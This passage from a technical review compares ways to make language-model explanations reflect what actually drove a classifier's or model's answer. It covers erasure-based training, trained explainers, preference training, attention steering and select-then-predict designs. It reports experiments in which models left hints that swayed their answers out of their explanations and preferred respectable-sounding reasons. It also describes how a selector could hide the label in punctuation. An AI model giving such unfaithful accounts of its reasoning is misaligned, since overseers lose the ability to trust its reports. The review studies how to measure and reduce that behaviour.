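Training could also have changed the classifier to match its explanations. After thousands of examples that label "save" as the important word in a post, the model may start to rely on "save" more when it classifies. Cheah and colleagues raise this possibility for their own training, which used labels based on how much each inserted word or phrase influenced the original model. They say part of their gain may come from the model's decisions shifting towards those outdated labels, and that they did not measure the shift. The explanations would then be accurate, but they would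 describe a classifier that the training had changed.

These causes can act together. Part of the smaller model's 0.18 gain on Sentiment140 could come from better lists and the rest from less stable labels.

### What the most frequent words can show

Doi and colleagues consider whether their models only learned a fixed trick for passing the test. After training the larger model on word lists for Sentiment140, they counted the words in its explanations that passed.

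| Test | Most frequent words in passing explanations |
|---|---|
| Word lists, Sentiment140 | not, no, good, don't, miss, hate, sad, can't, love, bad |
| Word lists, AGNews | Iraq, Afghan, Arafat, Iran, Oracle, Putin, Google, Baghdad, Microsoft, Stocks |
| Counterfactuals, Sentiment140 | (a deletion), happy, hate, good, bad, love, terrible, worse, great |

The words differ between tasks and styles. The researchers take this as a sign that the model may have a general ability to explain itself and does not rely on fixed heuristics.

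This rules out a very crude trick, such as always naming words from a list memorised during sentiment training, but it is little evidence for or against more flexible rules. A usable list has to copy its words from the text, and headlines contain "Iraq" and "Google" far more often than "hate". A model that followed the rule "name the word most closely associated with the label" would produce much the same table, as would many people.

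The result is also biased because the table counts only words from passing explanations, where the edit changed the label. Failed explanations could contain the same words. The untrained model's frequent words are missing, so it is unclear what training changed. If "not" were rare in the untrained model's explanations and common in the trained model's, that would at least show that the model had learned something from erasure that people tend to overlook.

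It would be better to use the same data to examine one word at a time. For example, the posts that contain "not" could be split by whether the word's influence on the trained classifier, as measured by erasure, is large or small. A model that names "not" whenever it appears will name it equally often in both groups, while a model that tracks its classifier will name it mostly in the large-influence group. A rule that takes the surrounding words into account could still pass this test, but it would have to predict the word's influence fairly well.

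### Controls that would separate the explanations

The easiest control is to blank a random word from each text and classify it again, with both the untrained and the trained model. If blanking a random word changes 5% of labels before training and 20% after, the classifier's labels have become easier to change. Work on images shows why this control is necessary. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which hiding a small part of a picture made a common type of image classifier give the wrong answer, whichever part was hidden.

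Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, used a related check. They masked the tokens of each text a fifth at a time, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. If the explanation is good, the label should change early when the most important tokens are masked first and late when the least important are masked first. But a classifier that changes its label whenever any tokens are masked will do so early in both orders.

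The random-word score $r$ and the ceiling $c$ put a faithfulness score $s$ in context:

$$q = \frac{s - r}{c - r}$$

A $q$ of 0 means the lists are no better than random words, and 1 means they are as good as any one-word list could be. Suppose an untrained model has $s = 0.12$, $r = 0.05$ and $c = 0.34$, which gives $q = 0.24$. If training raises $s$ to 0.30 and leaves $r$ and $c$ unchanged, $q$ rises to 0.86. But if training also raises $r$ to 0.19 and $c$ to 0.60, $q$ is only 0.27, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from the classifier.

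Scoring each model's lists on the other model's classifier also helps. In the following table, the top and bottom rows are the smaller model's actual scores on Sentiment140. The rows between them are invented to show the scores that different causes would produce.

| Lists written by | Texts classified by | Lists improved | Labels became easier to flip | Classifier moved towards the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
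| Untrained model | Untrained model | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Untrained model | Trained model | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Trained model | Untrained model | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

This comparison should include only texts to which both models give the same label, because a list of reasons for "Positive" can't explain a "Negative" label. The pattern in the last column would be hard to interpret, because the classifier may have come to rely on the listed words, or it may have changed for other reasons while the model learned to report the new behaviour accurately.

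None of these controls separates self-report from a good general rule about which words matter, since both would produce better lists. To separate them, a developer needs texts that two classifiers label the same way while relying on different words. The trained 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models could serve as the two classifiers, and erasure would identify the posts where they rely on different words. On those posts, a general rule would lead both models to name the same word, while self-report would lead each to name the word it relied on. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used a similar swap for prose explanations, replacing each one with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. It found that the models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour.

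A planted shortcut would be an even stricter test. After the explanation training, the developer could fine-tune the classifier so that a meaningless token decides the label, without showing the model any list that contains the token. A model that follows a rule about emotional words would keep naming "hate". A model might also name the token just because it looks odd, so the token should matter only in some texts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* includes a suitable design, in which the token decides the label only when a second special token is present. A self-reporting model should name the deciding token when both are present and omit it when the second is missing. A failure could also mean that the extra fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to explain, so the developer should check that its lists for ordinary texts are as faithful as before.

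## Other ways to bring explanations closer to what the model used

Doi and colleagues did not test whether a model learns to explain itself more easily than it learns to explain another. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, but their models wrote fixed sentences, not word lists. Most alternatives to training on words found by erasure also don't produce word lists, and this affects which ones are worth trying for someone who wants such a list.

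### Predicting the effect of removing part of the input

Li and colleagues separate the target, the model whose behaviour needs explaining, from the explainer. They keep the target's weights fixed and train the explainer, which is either a copy of the target or a different model, to predict what the target would do without part of its input.

They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, and added a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B", with the letter chosen at random. Running the target with and without the hint shows whether the hint changed its answer. The explainer reads the question and the hint, then completes one of two fixed sentences. One states that the answer would change to a particular letter without the hint, and the other that it would remain at a particular letter. Training minimises

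$$L(\mathcal{E}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde{x}}\bigl[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\bigl(T(\mathcal{M},x,\tilde{x}) \mid x,\tilde{x}\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $x$ is the question with its hint, $\tilde{x}$ is the hint, and $T(\mathcal{M},x,\tilde{x})$ is the sentence that correctly describes what the target $\mathcal{M}$ does when the hint is gone. $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability the explainer gives to that sentence. This is the same kind of loss that Doi and colleagues used, with the measured result of a removal as the target text.

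Keeping the target fixed avoids two problems with Doi's training, since the target's answers cannot become easier to change and the training examples cannot go out of date. But the explainer is then not quite the same model as the target, and Li and colleagues concede that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

Their privileged access hypothesis is that a copy of the target model, trained to explain the target, will be more accurate than a different model trained to do the same. The copy starts with the weights that produce the target's answers, while a different model has to infer the target's behavior from examples. To test this, they trained two models on about 12,600 questions per target and tested them on about 1,400. The table gives the share of test questions for which the whole sentence was right.

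| Explainer | Explaining Qwen3-8B | Explaining Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 63.8% |
| The target itself, untrained | 8.9% | 8.1% |

For each target, the best explainer was a copy of the same model. Qwen was far better at explaining itself than Llama was, but Llama explained Llama better than Qwen did, so the result does not simply reflect which model is stronger. The two columns are harder to compare with each other because the hint for Llama was worded differently and gave the letter as the answer to an earlier, unrelated question.

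The untrained models were very bad at predicting whether removing the hint would change their answers. Qwen predicted a change for only 8.6% of the questions, but its answer changed for about two thirds.

A fairly ordinary explanation for the copy's advantage is that, to complete the sentence, the explainer often has to know which letter the target would choose without the hint. A copy of Qwen can find that letter by answering the question, while Llama would often choose a different one. The advantage is smaller if the explainer only has to predict whether the answer changes. On that measure, Llama's macro-F1 was 74.2 when explaining itself, and Qwen's was 71.3 when explaining Llama. With Qwen as the target, the gap was still large (87.0 for Qwen and 70.5 for Llama).

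The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to simulate its own behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can inspect how it reached an answer. A user who only wants correct predictions may not care about the difference.

A closely related model can explain a target model about as well as an exact copy of the target can. In a separate experiment, explainers described the kinds of text that activate particular directions in the internal vectors of the target, Llama-3.1-8B. The slightly older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, a copy of the target scored 76.2, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more their internal activations resembled the target's.

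To get a word list this way, a developer would have to train an explainer on single-word removals and then query it about every word in a text. That takes about as many runs as erasure, which measures the effect of each removal directly. A much smaller explainer would need less compute, but it would probably resemble the target model less. Li and colleagues recommend checking these explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

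### Training on preferences between explanations

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, worked with explanations in ordinary prose. They trained models to write explanations that depend on the same parts of the input as the answer does:

1. Have the model answer a multiple-choice question, and compute how much each token of the input contributed to the answer.
2. Sample five explanations of that answer.
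3. Compute how much each token of the input contributed to the writing of each explanation.
4. Score each explanation by how closely its ranking of the tokens matches the ranking for the answer.
5. Train the model to prefer the explanation with the highest score to the one with the lowest.

The contributions come from LIME or a version of integrated gradients. Like CC-SHAP, described earlier, the score compares only these contributions, not the words the explanation mentions, so an explanation could in principle score well without naming the word that decided the answer.

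Step 4 uses Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. With four tokens, if the explanation only swaps the top two, the squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

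Admoni and colleagues preferred rank correlation to cosine similarity, which also depends on the size of the contributions, because it separated the five explanations better. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B's worst explanations averaged 0.05 and its best 0.32 by rank correlation, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 by cosine similarity. A wider spread gives training a clearer difference between better and worse explanations to learn from, but noise in the rankings would also widen the spread.

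Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs. For one pair, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(e^{+}\mid c)}{p_0(e^{+}\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(e^{-}\mid c)}{p_0(e^{-}\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

where $e^{+}$ is the preferred explanation, $e^{-}$ is the rejected one, and $c$ is the question with the model's answer. $p_0$ is the model before training, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the pair counts. The loss falls when the preferred explanation gains probability relative to the rejected one. A change that makes both explanations equally more likely has no effect on it.

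Admoni and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised training on the preferred explanations alone. The table gives the rank correlations for Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA, with contributions computed by LIME.

| Training | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.313 |
| DPO | 0.079 | 0.206 | 0.335 |
| Supervised | −0.035 | 0.107 | 0.245 |

DPO lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.3% to 69.7%. It also improved the explanations when the original model gave the answer and the trained one only explained it, with a mean of 0.202, so a developer could leave the classifier unchanged. Supervised training made the explanations considerably worse in this experiment, though the abstract describes it as failing to achieve comparable gains.

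The gain from DPO is small. Before any training, the best of five explanations averaged 0.313, so sampling five and keeping the best would have raised the score much more than training did. Some of that advantage is luck, since the highest of five noisy scores is usually too high. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because every text needs six LIME computations with 500 altered copies each, whereas training needs them only for the training texts.

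Models trained with LIME also improved on other sets of questions, where the mean correlation rose by about 10% to 14% of its starting value. The improvement did not extend to other ways of computing contributions. For models trained with integrated gradients, the mean correlation changed by less than 0.005 when scored with LIME.

The two methods also ranked the same explanation best out of five only about 20% of the time. The paper calls this agreement moderate, but it is what chance would give. Knowing which explanation ranks best under LIME therefore seems to give almost no information about which ranks best under integrated gradients. Admoni and colleagues argue that their models did not just learn the quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved, although training never used it. This is not very reassuring, since cosine similarity and the measure used in training both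 start from the same LIME scores.

The benefit almost vanished on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family. The worst explanation's correlation rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

### Why supervised training could still work for word lists

The failure of supervised training here doesn't necessarily contradict Doi's results, because learning from a one-word target is very different from learning from a paragraph. Training that makes "save" more likely as the model's answer must make other answers less likely, including the word the model would otherwise have listed, so it already involves a comparison with the wrong answers.

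An explanation in Admoni's experiments could be as long as 400 tokens. Most of those tokens serve grammar or restate the question, and many would also appear in a rejected explanation. Supervised training gives every token equal weight, so the model learns little about what made the chosen explanation better than the other four. DPO trains the model to distinguish the chosen explanation from a rejected one.

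The targets also have different sources. Erasure can find a word the model would never have listed, while the best of five samples is still something the model already tends to write. The tests differ too, so a model could improve on Doi's self-consistency check while getting worse at matching rankings.

These differences explain why supervised training might do little for prose explanations, but not why it made them worse. Admoni and colleagues report the comparison for only one model, one dataset and one way of computing contributions, so the result may not hold elsewhere. A developer could test whether preference training improves word lists by pairing the word found by erasure with the model's own choice wherever they differ, and training the model to prefer the word found by erasure.

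### Steering attention while the model explains

Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, improve prose explanations without any training. Attention layers control how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. After the model has answered, the method uses a version of LRP to compute how relevant each token of the question was to that answer. While the model writes its explanation, the method adds extra attention to the relevant tokens:

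$$A'_i = A_i + \alpha R_i$$

$A_i$ is the normal attention to token $i$, $R_i$ is the token's relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much relevance raises attention. With $\alpha = 0.06$, an attention of 0.02 rises to 0.08 for a token with relevance 1 and stays at 0.02 for a token with relevance 0.

Alon and colleagues do this in layers 17 to 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, around where the model's answer begins to stabilize. They chose the largest $\alpha$ that did not make the text noticeably repetitive. At higher values, the explanations can repeat the same few sentences in a loop.

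To test the method, they asked MMLU questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer C. For each type of hint, they kept 1,000 questions on which the model had switched to the hinted answer, and asked the model for its reasons. Another language model then judged whether each explanation relied on the hint. Each cell gives the share of explanations that did, before and after steering.

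| Hint | Asked for the reasons | Asked to point to the exact words in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the answer | 8.6% → 15.9% | 6.0% → 13.8% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 3.0% → 10.0% | 5.1% → 13.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 36.1% → 47.7% | 15.0% → 37.5% |
| Code that checks the answer | 2.8% → 10.7% | 2.6% → 11.5% |

The request in the last column comes closest to asking for an attribution-style explanation. It may be slightly unfair, because a model could reasonably treat the hint as separate from the question. Steering helped in all eight cases, but most explanations still left out the reason for the switch.

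Changing the request sometimes helped more than steering. When Alon and colleagues explicitly asked for any hint from outside the question, the rate for unauthorised access rose from 8.6% to 48.3% without steering, and to 62.3% with it. But a user has to suspect a hint before asking about one.

The models also seemed more likely to give reasons that sound respectable. Llama mentioned a Stanford professor's hint in 21.2% of its explanations but a taxi driver's in only 2.3%, even though the hint had changed the answer every time. Steering raised these figures to 43.8% and 13.0%.

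An explanation that mentions the hint can still be wrong about the rest. In one example, the model correctly answered that the amnion secretes the fluid around an embryo. The steered explanation mentioned that unauthorised access had influenced the choice, but it also included the false claim that the description fitted the chorion, a different option.

The main tests include only questions where the hint changed the answer, so they don't show how often a steered model would attribute its answer to a hint that made no difference. A developer would need to measure this before trusting the explanations. The method adds little computation (one backward pass per text) but needs the model's weights, so Alon and colleagues could test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash but not steer them.

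Steering is of little use to someone who wants a word list, because the relevance scores that guide it already rank the tokens and a program can print the highest-scoring ones.

### Letting the classifier see only the selected words

A select-then-predict classifier does produce a word list, and the list comes with a guarantee. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, use one network to select words from the text and a second to predict the label from those words alone. They train both together to minimise a loss of the form

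$$\ell\bigl(f(x_z),\,y\bigr) + \lambda_1\sum_i z_i + \lambda_2\sum_i |z_i - z_{i-1}|$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the selector keeps word $i$ and 0 otherwise, $x_z$ is the text reduced to the kept words, $f$ is the second network and $y$ is the correct label. The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises selections scattered across the text.

Training the two networks together is awkward because keeping a word is a yes-or-no choice, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through it. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) trains them one after the other. It fits a classifier to full texts, uses that classifier's computed attributions to select words, and then trains a second classifier on only the selected words to supply the label.

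If the second classifier receives only the word "excellent" from the Dana Marsh review, the critic's name cannot have affected it directly, so there is no need to blank out words to check.

The selector did see it, though. It may have learned that Marsh's reviews are positive, and passed on "excellent" because that word leads the second classifier to answer "Positive". The list would then accurately show what the second classifier read, but the developer would still not find out that the name decided the label. When a review contains both praise and complaints, the selector may in effect choose the label by choosing which to pass on.

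Joint training can lead the selector to encode the predicted label in its choice of tokens. For example, it could pass on a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one, and the second network would learn to predict the label from the punctuation mark. Training the networks separately removes the incentive for such a code, but it doesn't explain why the selected words were important to the first model. That requires another explanation method, which has the usual difficulties.

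The guarantee also doesn't mean that every listed word was necessary. The second classifier may ignore some of the words it receives, and words the selector left out might have led to the same label. If the selector passes on only "terrible" from "A terrible, boring film", the list could fail a self-consistency check on the whole system, because "boring" remains in the text when "terrible" is removed.

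This approach replaces the existing classifier, so it can't explain decisions the old one already made. The new classifier may also be less accurate, for instance if it receives "good" without the "not" in front of it. A developer can build a rough version with a closed model by asking it for the important words in one session and having it classify only those words in another. The developer then has to use the label from the second session, because the guarantee doesn't cover a label based on the full text.

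### Choosing a method

A developer who wants to know which words influenced an existing classifier will usually do better with erasure than with any of these methods. Select-then-predict is worth considering when the developer can replace the classifier and needs to limit what it reads. For prose explanations from an open model, attention steering takes the least effort to try.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Output | Guarantee |
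|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | The target's answers, and the weights of the target or a similar model | Two runs of the target per training example, then fine-tuning; one reply per question afterwards | A fixed sentence about one part of the input | None for a new text, but removing that part checks the prediction |
| Preference training | Weights | Six attribution computations per training text, then fine-tuning; one reply per text afterwards | Prose | None for a single text; average agreement with one attribution method may rise |
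| Attention steering | Weights and control of the attention layers | One extra backward pass per text | Prose | None; influential hints appeared in more explanations in tests |
| Select-then-predict | Ability to train and deploy a new classifier | Training two networks, then running both on every text | A word list | The final classifier read only the listed words; the selection remains unexplained |
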